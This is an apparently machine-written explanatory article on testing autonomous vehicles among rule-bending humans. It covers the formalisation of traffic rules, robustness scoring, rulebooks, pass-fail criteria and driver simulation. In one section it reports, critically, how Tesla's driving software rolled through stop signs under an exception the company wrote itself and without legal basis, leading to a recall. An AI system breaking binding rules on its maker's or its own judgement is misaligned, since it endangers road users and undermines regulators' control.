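# Testing autonomous agents among people who follow rules only partly

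## What is tested, and why written rules do not settle it

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions toward a goal someone has given it. Driverless taxis, delivery robots and software assistants built on language models are all examples. Many of them work in mixed human environments, where people and machines act side by side and have to adjust to each other. People there keep some rules strictly, bend others, and settle a good deal by unwritten habits. Testing an agent there means finding out whether it completes its task without harm and whether the people around it would accept the way it did so.

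### A four-way stop

Some American junctions have a stop sign on every approach. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, the Swiss technical university, the written rule there is that every driver makes a full stop, cars cross in order of arrival, and the car on the right goes first if two arrive together. Suppose a driverless car arrives third. The first driver slows to walking pace and rolls through without stopping. The second driver, who now has the right to go, waves the driverless car on instead of going. The driverless car has a second or two to decide whether to move out of turn.

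This scene illustrates most of the field's terms. A norm is a shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not, which other people uphold by their reactions. A law is a norm that a public authority has written down and can enforce with formal penalties, such as the requirement to stop fully at the junction. A convention is a pattern that each person follows because they expect everyone else to follow it, such as reading a raised hand as "go ahead". A sanction is any reaction that marks behaviour as a violation, from a horn or a rebuke to a fine. If the driverless car sat still after the wave, the driver behind might well honk, and that would be a sanction even if no law obliged the car to accept the offer. Partial compliance means following a rule only at some times, in some places or to some degree. For example, the driver who rolled through may stop fully at the next junction, where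 a police car is waiting.

Real junctions look much like this one. *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, an account by social scientists who advised an engineering team, describes what they called "piggybacking" at four-way stops. A driver crosses out of turn alongside a car whose turn it is, because that car is blocking the driver who should go next. This breaks the order-of-arrival rule, but other drivers accept it. The social scientists also photographed a pedestrian who held her partner back and waved a driver on. The driver then waved the pair across, and they went. In the ABA Journal's *How will driverless vehicles resolve right-of-way issues?*, engineering professor John Lee describes drivers making agreements "on the fly" through eye contact, and asks where an autonomous vehicle's eyes are.

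### Four ways in which a norm can be incomplete

The first kind of gap is a situation the rule does not cover. The order-of-arrival rule, as summarised above, has no step for a driver who declines a turn, so it does not cover the wave. Legislators sometimes anticipate a gap and set a default. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, caps the combined horizontal acceleration of vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers at 2.4 metres per second squared where no specific traffic rule applies. It also allows that exceeding the cap might be appropriate in an emergency, so a smaller gap remains.

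Rules can also conflict. A police officer may wave traffic through a junction against the signal, and Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) lists this among the cases that safety tests should include. Drivers generally know that the officer outranks the light, but they also have to know when the officer's instruction still applies. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, issued a recall in November 2026 over junctions that police control by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of the company's filing and not a strong source, describes the crash behind the recall. On 8 May 2026 a robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision,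 although the instruction to wait still applied.

Many duties are written as open standards, such as "reasonable care", which apply to every case without specifying in advance what each one requires. The European regulation requires "safe speeds" and "appropriate distances" without giving a figure for either. Drafters of the new United Nations rules on automated driving had the same difficulty with a ban on unreasonable disruption to traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises the working papers, the United Kingdom proposed in April 2026 to clarify that joining from an on-ramp, slowing for a light and waiting at an unprotected turn are all normal, although each may force other drivers to adjust their speed. The examples help, but someone must still judge how many seconds of waiting would be unreasonable.

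Finally, a rule may be clear on paper while people ignore it and nobody enforces it. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a San Francisco driver says she makes "California rolling stops", but only when it is safe. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. An agent that follows the written rule will surprise drivers who expect a rolling stop. How often people break such rules has to be measured, and it varies by place and hour.

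### Why nobody can write the full list

A recent incident suggests that writing better rules will not be enough. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol slowed traffic on a freeway near San Francisco to clear debris, a manoeuvre that Californians call a traffic break. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo tried to find a way past, and officers moved their cruisers to close the gap. Hogan recalls that he did not know what a traffic break was when he first met one, but he saw police cars swerving ahead with their lights on, so he slowed down and stayed behind them.

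Economists and lawyers have a theory of what Hogan did, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies it to machines. The paper starts from an ideal that economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what a worker will receive for every action in every state of the world. A reward function, the formula that scores an agent's behaviour during training, has the same form because it assigns a value R(s, a) to each action *a* in each state *s*. If either were complete and correct, the worker or the machine would do what the principal wanted in all circumstances.

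Nobody manages to write a complete contract, one that specifies the right action in every state. People cannot foresee every state, and working out the right action for those they do foresee takes time and money. Some important conditions are impossible to describe precisely or to prove to a court. Sometimes the parties leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later or expect a judge to fill it in. Even a contract that looks complete can have gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover the case where a hurricane destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels to most of these reasons in the design of reward functions, and conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable.

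Contracts nevertheless work, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their argument on the reason. They borrow an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. The room was empty in training, but in use a vase stands in the path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward function contains nothing about vases. A person hired on the same terms walks around it. She reads into her contract an implied term against breaking things, because she can predict how her employer, a court or her neighbours would react. Her prediction also depends on context. She may knock over the vase and expect no blame if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and time is short, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that designers could write a community's norms into a machine, which they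 consider as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can predict what a community would penalise.

That last step is a conjecture, as they acknowledge. The analogy is also weaker for machines, because a worker fears dismissal and feels shame, while a robot does neither unless someone builds in a substitute. The two authors concede that external penalties seem hard to transfer. A developer could also object that traffic law is far more detailed than a contract for moving boxes, so the remaining gaps may be too rare to matter. The argument from contracts cannot answer this, since it shows that gaps exist but not how common they are. Experience with large fleets gives some reason to doubt that they are so rare. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* recounts how robotaxis blocked junctions as a crowd of more than 100,000 left San Francisco's Fourth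 of July fireworks, and quotes a federal regulator's letter from the same month: "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". An event that one driver meets once in ten years will happen to a fleet of nearly 4,000 cars about once a day.

An agent can pass a test of the written rules and still behave unacceptably, because the test omits whatever the rules omit. In December 2025, for example, a power cut darkened traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. But the cars sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm a choice, and so many asked at once that a backlog formed and some cars stood waiting long enough to add to the congestion. Fortune's *What happened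 when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) relays reports of blocked junctions and worse gridlock. Checking each crossing against the four-way-stop rule would have recorded thousands of passes without detecting the cars' contribution to the congestion.

A strict reading of the rule would also produce the opposite error, failing a car for piggybacking, which other drivers accept and the engineers in the field study were eager to program. Still, the fact that people break a law does not entitle an agent to break it too. The European Commission requires automated vehicles to comply with the traffic rules of the country they operate in, and The Wall Street Journal reports that police in San Bruno, California, pulled a Waymo over after an illegal U-turn. Testers should record legality and acceptability as separate verdicts and state which one prevails when they differ.

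There is another reason to score both. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work in economics about jobs where an employer can measure only some parts of the work. For example, teachers who are paid by test scores will teach to the test. In driving, speed and crashes are easy to score but making room for other drivers is hard, so a developer who optimises for speed and crashes may make the agent worse at making room.

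In *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) define socially compliant driving as predictable behaviour that meets the social expectations of other road users, including informal rules and local driving cultures. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that informal norms apply to following distance, merging and even how drivers display attention or inattention, and suggests that typical interactions may differ by region. This local variation complicates testing, because a verdict on acceptability applies, at least initially, to the place where the tester obtained it.

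### The parts of a driving test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that, while active, performs the whole driving task without a human driver. The European Commission divides that task into operational functions, such as braking for a hazard, which take milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or judging a gap, which take seconds. The task doesn't include choosing the destination, but it does include signalling and gesturing, so waving to another driver at a four-way stop is part of driving under European law.

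The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and hours. The manufacturer sets it, and under the European regulation the vehicle must detect when it reaches the limits of its ODD and stop safely. A narrow ODD removes many unforeseen cases, which is the best practical reply to the argument from contracts, but it removes fewer of the social ones. The regulation lists seven conditions that a system must detect, including rain, fog, light and road markings, but none concerns how people in the area behave.

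A scenario describes a scene and how it unfolds. Testers write scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is written in words, such as "a car reaches a four-way stop just after another car, which rolls through". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of zero to three seconds between the arrivals and a rolling speed of 5 to 15 kilometres an hour. A concrete scenario fixes the values, say at 1.2 seconds and 8 kilometres an hour, so a tester can run it.

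In a closed-loop simulation, the other participants react to what the tested system does. In a replayed recording they cannot, so the other driver rolls through at the recorded moment whatever the tested car does. Replay therefore cannot show what happens if the car hesitates after someone waves it on, because the person in the recording never saw it hesitate. A closed loop replaces that person with a simulated driver or pedestrian who may wave again, give up or go. The result depends on how closely the simulated behavior resembles that of real people.

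### Why driving became the main testing ground

Few other activities give a tester as much to work with as driving. Traffic law is written and public, so it provides at least a first draft of the norms. Behaviour on roads is recorded in sources such as roadside video and the vehicles' own logs. Harm can also be counted. Streetsblog USA cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Regulators have begun to demand such evidence. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules require manufacturers to show compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The approval regulation is still a draft and not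 yet in force anywhere. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted and take effect unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July 2026.

These advantages favour the written part of the norm. Streetsblog notes that crash counts leave out blocked bike lanes and delayed ambulances. They also leave out the night-time honking at Waymo's depots described in the Los Angeles Times column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026). The European regulation requires an automated vehicle to log 17 kinds of event, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres and aborted lane changes. Honking by other drivers, the most common sanction on the road, is not among them, so it may go unrecorded.

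To reach a verdict on the driverless car at the four-way stop, an evaluator has to make a series of decisions, each of which constrains the next. The first is which unwritten rules to include alongside the written ones, and how to state them all exactly enough to check against a log. The evaluator then needs simulated participants who roll through the stop and wave others on about as often as real people do. To estimate the residual risk, the rate of harm that remains after testing, the evaluator must choose scenarios and weight them by exposure, meaning how often each occurs per kilometre or hour of real use. The evaluator must also set a pass mark, often by comparison with a reference driver, a model of how a human would handle the same scenario, and then check the verdict against the record from real streets. Where the rules did not cover a situation, the evaluator must find out whether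 the agent can learn a norm from other people's reactions, and can score joint success, which counts completing the task and keeping the norm as one outcome. Finally, the evaluator must judge external validity, the degree to which the result holds for people, places or tasks that were not in the test.

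## Writing down the rules an agent is judged by

Before a computer can check a driving log for compliance with a rule such as "stop", someone has to translate the rule into a condition on quantities in the log, such as speed, position and time. Engineers call this formalisation, and they have done much of it for traffic law. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) formalised rules for dual carriageways in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, arguing that traffic rules are too fuzzy for machines to follow as they stand. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues covered motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, and had to draw on German regulations, an international treaty and court decisions because no single text contained the whole rule.

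### From a stop sign to a formula

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff then formalized the rules for junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. Their method has four steps: extract a rule from the legal sources, make it concrete, find the predicates it needs, and write the formula. A predicate is a statement about the logged data that is either true or false at each moment.

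Their stop-sign rule shows what each step adds. In their translation, the German sign means a driver "must stop and give way". The concrete version requires the car to stand still in front of the stop line for a set time before it enters the junction. It has two main predicates. "Stop line in front" is true when the line lies ahead of the car and less than 1 metre away. "Standstill" is true when the car's speed is within 0.1 metres per second (m/s) of zero.

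The last step uses temporal logic, a notation that adds time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Linear temporal logic, which Esterle and colleagues used, can express that one event must come before another, but not how long a state must last. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals, so it can express a three-second stop. With the predicates in words, the formula is:

G( passing the stop line AND at a stop sign AND no working traffic light → O( G[0, 3 s]( stop line in front AND standstill ) ) )

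G means "at every moment from now on", or "at every moment in the interval" if an interval follows it. O means "at some earlier moment". So whenever the car crosses the line at a stop sign, it must earlier have stood still within a metre of the line for three full seconds.

A car that never meets a stop sign satisfies the formula automatically, because the condition to the left of the arrow never becomes true. This can inflate compliance rates. Maierhofer and colleagues ran the formula on vehicles that a drone had filmed at two German junctions, and about 90 percent complied. They call this comparatively low, because most of those vehicles never passed the stop sign. If, for illustration, three-quarters of them did not, then only 60 percent of the drivers who faced the sign would have complied. A tester who reports a compliance rate should count only the occasions on which the rule applied.

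The formulas also cover only what their writers included. This set assumes a clear view of the junction and leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers. A monitor built from it could therefore not have checked whether the Waymo robotaxi in the May 2026 crash obeyed the officer's signal to wait.

### By how much a car kept or broke the rule

A true-or-false verdict treats a car that creeps over the line the same as one that races over it. Signal temporal logic, a relative of the two logics above that works on continuous measurements, allows a finer score called robustness. The score is positive if the car kept the rule and negative if the car broke it, and its size shows by how much.

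The calculation works from the inside of the formula outwards. Each comparison gives a margin, so "speed is at most 0.1 m/s" becomes 0.1 − v, where v is the current speed. "At some moment" takes the largest margin in the interval, because the condition only has to hold once. "Throughout" takes the smallest, because the condition has to hold the whole time. Likewise, "or" takes the larger of two scores and "and" takes the smaller.

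A simpler stop rule than the German one requires a car to slow to 0.1 m/s or less at some moment in the 3 seconds before it reaches the stop line. The score is the largest value of 0.1 − v over those 3 seconds, where v is the car's speed in m/s. If a car slows from 4 m/s to 1.2 m/s and then speeds up again, 0.1 − v rises from −3.9 to −1.1 before falling. The score is therefore −1.1, which means the car broke the rule by 1.1 m/s.

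A car that comes to a complete stop scores +0.1, the highest possible score, because speed cannot fall below zero. The score therefore ranks incomplete stops by how bad they are but is the same for every full stop. It also depends heavily on how the rule is worded. A car that stands still for one second and then pulls away scores +0.1 on the simple rule. If the rule requires standing still for three seconds, as Maierhofer and colleagues require, the tester has to find the three-second window in which the car's top speed was lowest. If that speed was 1.5 m/s, the car scores −1.4 and clearly fails, even though the same drive passes the simple rule.

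In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider robustness useful for duties such as keeping a "sufficient" distance, where the margin matters more than a simple pass or fail. But margins for different rules come in different units, so nobody can say whether being 1.1 m/s too fast at a stop line is worse than being 1.1 metres too close to a cyclist until someone decides how the two rules compare.

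### Who chose 0.1 metres per second

Maierhofer and colleagues list both the speed threshold and the three-second duration as "user-defined" parameters, meaning that the people running the evaluation set them, not a legislature. Maierhofer and colleagues say the 0.1 m/s threshold allows for measurement error, which is reasonable because a sensor may report slight movement when a car is standing still. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, use the same figure and also call it user-defined.

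The car that slowed to 1.2 m/s fails if the speed threshold is 0.1 m/s, but passes by 0.3 m/s if the threshold is 1.5 m/s, roughly walking pace. Rolling stops fall between these two values, so whoever sets the threshold also decides whether a rolling stop is a violation. In the German recordings, most of the drivers who failed had passed the line slowly without stopping. Some others failed on position because they had stopped on the line or just beyond it.

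Open-ended standards leave even more for the engineer to decide. German law forbids a turning driver to endanger others, and Maierhofer and colleagues had to define "endanger" in seconds and metres. In their version, a car that crosses another's path must be at least 1.0 second ahead of the other car, or wait 0.5 seconds after it has left. The crossing car must also not make the other car brake, which they define as slowing at 1 metre per second squared or more within 15 metres of the crossing car.

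To some extent this is engineering judgement presented as law, although the team cites court rulings and a legal commentary for the definition and had advice from lawyers at the University of Würzburg. A human examiner who fails a driver for "endangering" someone also applies a threshold, but never has to state it. Others can challenge a written threshold, and a tester can vary it to see whether the verdict changes. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, store each simulated run as a log file and apply the scoring rules afterwards, so a tester can change a rule and score every old run again without repeating it. If a car fails with the threshold at 0.1 m/s and passes at 0.2, the result may reflect sensor noise, but noise does not explain a failure that persists at 1.0.

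### When a car cannot keep every rule

Writing rules formally makes conflicts between them easier to find. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each traffic rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and permitted steps with clocks attached. Running two of these automata in parallel can show whether a driver might reach a situation where no step satisfies both rules. The tester must still decide which rule should take priority.

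The usual way to write down these rules is a rulebook, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, and each path gets a number for how badly it breaks each rule, with zero meaning not at all. To choose between two paths, one prefers the path with the lower number on the highest-ranked rule, moving to the next rule only if the paths tie. The original version lets the writer leave some pairs of rules unranked. Manas, Keser and Knoll describe a later version by Xiao and colleagues in which every pair is ranked. The approach is still being developed, for example in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), where "lexicographic" refers to this rule-by-rule comparison.

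Suppose a van has broken down on a two-lane road with a solid centre line. The automated car behind it can wait two minutes for the van to be towed, or cross the line by 0.9 metres into the empty opposite lane and drive around it. Three rules apply, the last being that a car should not stay stopped for more than 30 seconds when there is a clear way past.

| Rule, highest rank first | Waiting | Driving around |
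|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | 0 | 0 |
| Do not cross a solid line | 0 | 0.9 m |
| Do not stand needlessly for more than 30 s | 90 s | 0 |

The two paths tie on collisions, and waiting wins because it doesn't cross the line. Unfortunately, waiting would still win if the van stayed there all day, because a strict ranking never allows a small breach of a higher rule to prevent a large breach of a lower one. Swapping the lower two rules makes the car drive around the van, but it would then also cross a solid line to save a single second beyond the 30. If driving around would cause a crash with an oncoming car, waiting wins under either ranking, as it should.

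An exception handles this case better. Manas and Paschke define an exception as a case where a rule does not apply or another rule overrides it, and a violation as a case where someone breaks the rule. Britain's Highway Code makes an exception for this situation, letting drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. If the tester adds this exception to the rule, driving around the vehicle scores zero on the line rule and wins on the third rule, with no change to the ranking.

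Exceptions come in layers. The prohibition on crossing returns if the opposite lane is not clear, and a police officer's signal might override all of this. Each layer needs its own predicate and threshold. For example, the van must stand for some minimum time before it counts as broken down rather than waiting at a light. If that time is too short, the car will swing out to overtake a queue. Under the rulebook, the log still shows driving around the van as a violation that somebody has to justify, while under the exception there is nothing to justify. It seems sensible to use exceptions wherever the law has them and to keep rankings for real conflicts between rules.

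Exceptions are easy to write wrongly, as an example from Manas and Paschke shows. Their basic rule is that a car at a red light must stop before the line. Their exception, joined with an "or", lets the car cross the line if an emergency vehicle is behind it. For the test, they edited one version of their recorded scenarios by hand so that the car stayed put and blocked the emergency vehicle, and they count this version as a violation. But read literally, their formula would pass it, because a car that stays behind the line satisfies the first half of the "or". The formula allows the car to make way but doesn't require it to, which would take a separate rule. For brevity, they also leave out any check that the siren or blue light is on.

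### Criteria that one run can fail, and criteria that need many

Even a well-written rule leaves open how many breaches a system may commit before it fails. Myers and Saigol, writing for a British project on approving automated vehicles, propose two kinds of criterion. A prescriptive criterion is a rule the vehicle must always follow. A single breach fails the whole system, because Myers and Saigol regard it as evidence of a design flaw. A risk-based criterion limits how often certain outcomes may happen. Each run receives only a severity level, from cosmetic damage to life-threatening injury, and the system is judged on many runs together.

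A risk-based criterion limits the share of runs that may end in an outcome of a given severity. The limit is λ/e, where λ is the rate of such outcomes that the regulator tolerates per hour of use, and e is the scenario's exposure, the tester's estimate of how often it occurs per hour of use. For example, if a regulator tolerates one serious injury per million hours at stop signs, and a car meets two stop signs an hour, then at most one run in two million may end in a serious injury.

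Testing against limits this small takes a great many runs. Myers and Saigol consider a limit of one severe outcome in 10 million runs and imagine a vehicle that completes 10 million runs without one. This does not yet show that the vehicle is safe enough, because a vehicle exactly at the limit would do equally well 37 percent of the time. Two severe outcomes would not show that it is unsafe either, because a vehicle at the limit would have two or more 26 percent of the time. Myers and Saigol give 18 percent, but that is the chance of exactly two.

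Myers and Saigol treat the rule against causing a collision as prescriptive, meaning that a single breach fails the system. Rules on safety margins and consideration for others are risk-based, so a breach receives a severity level instead. For example, braking gently for something that human drivers cannot yet see might confuse them, but an occasional instance is tolerable. Traffic rules are prescriptive when everyone else behaves reasonably, so one rolling stop at a quiet junction fails the system. If the car rolls over the line to escape a lorry about to hit it from behind, the breach only receives a severity level. Myers and Saigol defend this as close to current practice, since the authorities would not typically prosecute a driver who broke a rule to avoid a crash.

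The threshold matters more in a prescriptive test than in a risk-based one. A borderline run changes a risk estimate by only one count in millions, but in a prescriptive test with a limit of 0.1 m/s, a single run at 0.12 m/s fails the vehicle, just as a run at 5 m/s would. Testers who use prescriptive criteria should therefore allow for sensor error and report the robustness score next to the verdict.

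### The law as written, or the rule as people apply it

All of this assumes that the tester knows which rule to formalise. Tesla and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) came to disagree about which rule should apply to rolling stops. Tesla's driver-assistance software, then called Full Self-Driving (Beta), leaves a human driver responsible for the car. From October 2020 it included an option to roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to the recall report that Tesla filed with NHTSA in January 2022, the car did this only when it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

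Tesla had in effect added an exception to the stop rule. The exception's conditions resemble those a human driver might give for rolling through, but they came from Tesla and had no basis in traffic law. Under the simple stop rule, rolling through at 5.6 miles per hour (2.5 m/s) scores −2.4. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and removed the option with a software update. It reported that it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the option.

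In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because their driving software might, among other things, enter a junction with a stop sign without stopping fully or drive straight on from a turn-only lane. The recall notice warned of cars crossing junctions "in an unlawful or unpredictable manner". In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations while the software was in use, including driving through red lights and into opposing lanes.

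The main argument for this strictness is scale. A driver who rolls through an empty junction is responsible for one decision, but a company that programs its cars to do the same decides for every car at every junction, including those where the sensors have missed a cyclist. The law is also a standard that anyone can look up and that a company can't quietly adjust to suit its product.

Those who favour matching what drivers actually do can reply that the written law is less definite than this suggests, since it specifies neither the 0.1 m/s nor the three seconds. They can also argue that drivers predict each other largely from habit. A car that stands for three seconds at an empty junction is lawful but may still surprise the driver behind, and NHTSA listed "unpredictable" next to "unlawful". However, the argument about thresholds applies only to borderline speeds. Reasonable people may disagree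 about 0.1 or 0.3 m/s, but a car doing 2.5 m/s has not stopped in any ordinary sense of the word.

The case for matching what people do in practice is stronger where obeying the rule disadvantages other people. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 specialists in automated vehicles about such a situation. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, and the paper's table of participants lists seven in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. The researchers recruited them through their own professional networks and referrals, and about half of the 35 people they approached agreed to take part.

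Each expert first answered open questions about what an automated vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre. The researchers sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including legal compliance, safety, comfort, efficiency and local custom. The experts then watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbade crossing, the opposite lane was empty, and the passenger was on the way to an important meeting. The interviewer asked what would happen next and why.

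Many experts predicted what the car would do. Some expected it to stay behind the cyclist because its makers program it to obey the law, and several expected the human driver to take over and pass. Some also volunteered what the car *should* do. Only one expert, the group's only legal specialist, said it should stay behind. Several others wanted it to cross the lines, arguing that following closely puts stress on the cyclist and that a slow queue frustrates other drivers and may tempt them into risks. Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should always come first and that legality should be the default, with limited exceptions where obeying the law defeats more important values.

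This is weak evidence about what the public would accept, because the sample was small and came partly from the researchers' own contacts, with one lawyer and apparently nobody representing cyclists or the police. The questions also asked for predictions, so the views on what the car should do come only from participants who volunteered them. Some answers are hard to classify. Suryana and colleagues cite one expert both as an advocate of strict rule-following and as one of those who would have the car pass. Another would let a car exceed the speed limit to match the traffic around it if keeping to the limit was more dangerous, but wanted it to follow the law at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore it. This second position is at least coherent, since safety decides both cases, but it doesn't support copying what people do.

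Common practice is not a sufficient standard for judging an agent, because drivers have bad habits as well as harmless ones. Some pass stopped school buses. If a tester accepts only the harmless habits, the standard becomes the tester's judgement of what is harmless. Practice also changes. A large fleet that copies rolling stops makes them more common, which then seems to confirm that they are normal.

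The two approaches give different results in the cyclist case. Nobody in the video behaves unreasonably, so under Myers and Saigol's scheme the traffic rules apply in full and a car that crosses the double line fails, but several of the interviewed experts would have it cross. One of them pointed out that in Britain a driver may cross the line to pass a cyclist riding below 10 miles per hour. The approaches agree there because the legislator has already written the exception. Much of the dispute is therefore about who may write exceptions, and Tesla's mistake was to write one itself. A tester can leave that to legislators by formalising the law with its official exceptions, scoring compliance prescriptively, and judging acceptability separately. Legislators could use the acceptability judgments to decide whether the law needs another exception. They would lose that information if the tester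 simply raised the stopping threshold to 1.5 m/s because most local drivers roll rather than stop.

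## Modelling people who follow rules only partly

A tester can use a stop rule with a fixed threshold to score the automated car, but not to decide how the other drivers in the simulation should behave. If those drivers all stop fully, the test leaves out the rolling stops that the car will meet on real streets. If they break rules too often, or in ways that people never do, the car may fail only because the simulation is unrealistic. The tester therefore has to find out how often and in what circumstances people follow each rule, and then build simulated participants who roughly match them.

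### How often people break traffic rules

Speeding is the easiest violation to measure, because automatic roadside counters can record it. The Department for Transport reports in *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* that in 2024, 43 percent of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads and 44 percent on motorways, but only 9 percent on single carriageways with the national speed limit. The rate also varies by hour and year. Business Motoring's *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT*, a trade-press article on the same data, gives a rate of 70 percent on 30 mph roads at five in the morning and an overall rate of 51 percent for 2018.

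All these figures describe drivers who have nothing to slow them down. According to the government's page *speeds statistics* (2013), they come from about 80 counters deliberately placed away from anything that might restrict drivers, such as hills, junctions, sharp corners and speed cameras. A tester who wants to simulate a busy high street therefore needs other numbers.

For most other rules, someone has to watch the road or review video to measure compliance. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* reports an earlier count at a zebra crossing without traffic lights. In 34 percent of observations, vehicles did not give way and the pedestrian crossed after they had passed. Another 46 percent of pedestrians waited until the vehicles stopped, 18 percent waited until they slowed, and 2 percent crossed without waiting for any reaction. This is a single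 second-hand count, so it is more useful as an illustration than as an estimate of the rate. *Eye image effect in the context of pedestrian safety* cites research in which pedestrians crossed on red less often on roads with more lanes, while feeling safe in a group could make them take more risks.

Rolling stops and red-light running are even harder to measure, because the count depends on how a violation is defined. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, ran an automatic rule checker over the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The checker found a traffic-rule violation in 20.7 percent of the scenes. This doesn't mean that one driver in five broke a rule, because a scene can contain dozens of road users and the checker also counts standing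 still at a green light, which police would rarely act on.

A single violation rate would therefore be wrong almost everywhere. A simulation in which 30 percent of drivers speed has too few speeders in town and more than three times as many as there really are on British single carriageways. An average also does not show who speeds. The 43 percent could mean that 43 percent of drivers always speed and the rest never do, or that every driver speeds on 43 percent of such roads. If a tester follows one car along three of these roads, the chance that it speeds on all three is 43 percent under the first reading and 8 percent under the second. The difference matters for an automated car that predicts a driver's behaviour from what he has already done, because under the second reading his past behaviour contains no information. Roadside counters cannot show which reading is correct, since they do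 not follow individual cars.

### Recorded and hand-written drivers

The simplest way to include real violations is to replay recorded traffic, which preserves the speed and timing of every rolling stop. But recorded drivers can't react to the tested car, which is why Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, consider even perfectly recorded traffic unrealistic in closed-loop tests. Replay is still useful for checking what a car perceives and for testing the first second or two of an encounter, before the tested car departs from the recording.

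Hand-written models respond to the traffic around them. In the best known, the Intelligent Driver Model, a car accelerates towards a desired speed and brakes as the gap to the car ahead closes. A tester can give 43 percent of the cars a desired speed above the limit, so the model handles speeding quite well. It does not include waving someone through or misjudging a light unless a programmer adds them. In *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections*, Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) say that such models reproduce the overall flow of traffic well but poorly reproduce the varied and sometimes aggressive or distracted behaviour at junctions. They add that the data for tuning the models to individual drivers is rarely available. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes such models as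 overly accommodating.

A simulation whose drivers are too accommodating can make almost any automated car look safe. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) tested the same simple automated car in two kinds of traffic, in 400-metre runs. In SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator with hand-written drivers, the car never crashed. In traffic modelled on real driving data, it crashed 276 times, or 5.5 times in every 100,000 runs. SUMO's designers built it to run without accidents, so the lack of crashes there does not show whether the car is safe.

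One remedy is to add mistakes on purpose. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) keeps the usual car-following and lane-changing models but makes the simulated drivers occasionally inattentive, because studies of crash causes identify failure to notice something as the major factor. The method sets the probability of each kind of mistake so that the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes match five years of crash records from Michigan.

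### Drivers who weigh other people's time

Inattention explains some violations, but drivers also cut in, hold back or wave others on because of how much they care about the other person. Social psychologists measure this with social value orientation, an angle φ that describes how someone trades their own reward against another person's. Schwarting and colleagues brought the idea to automated driving in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), and Dong and colleagues took their definition of socially compliant driving from the same work. The driver's utility is:

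U = cos(φ) · own reward + sin(φ) · other's reward

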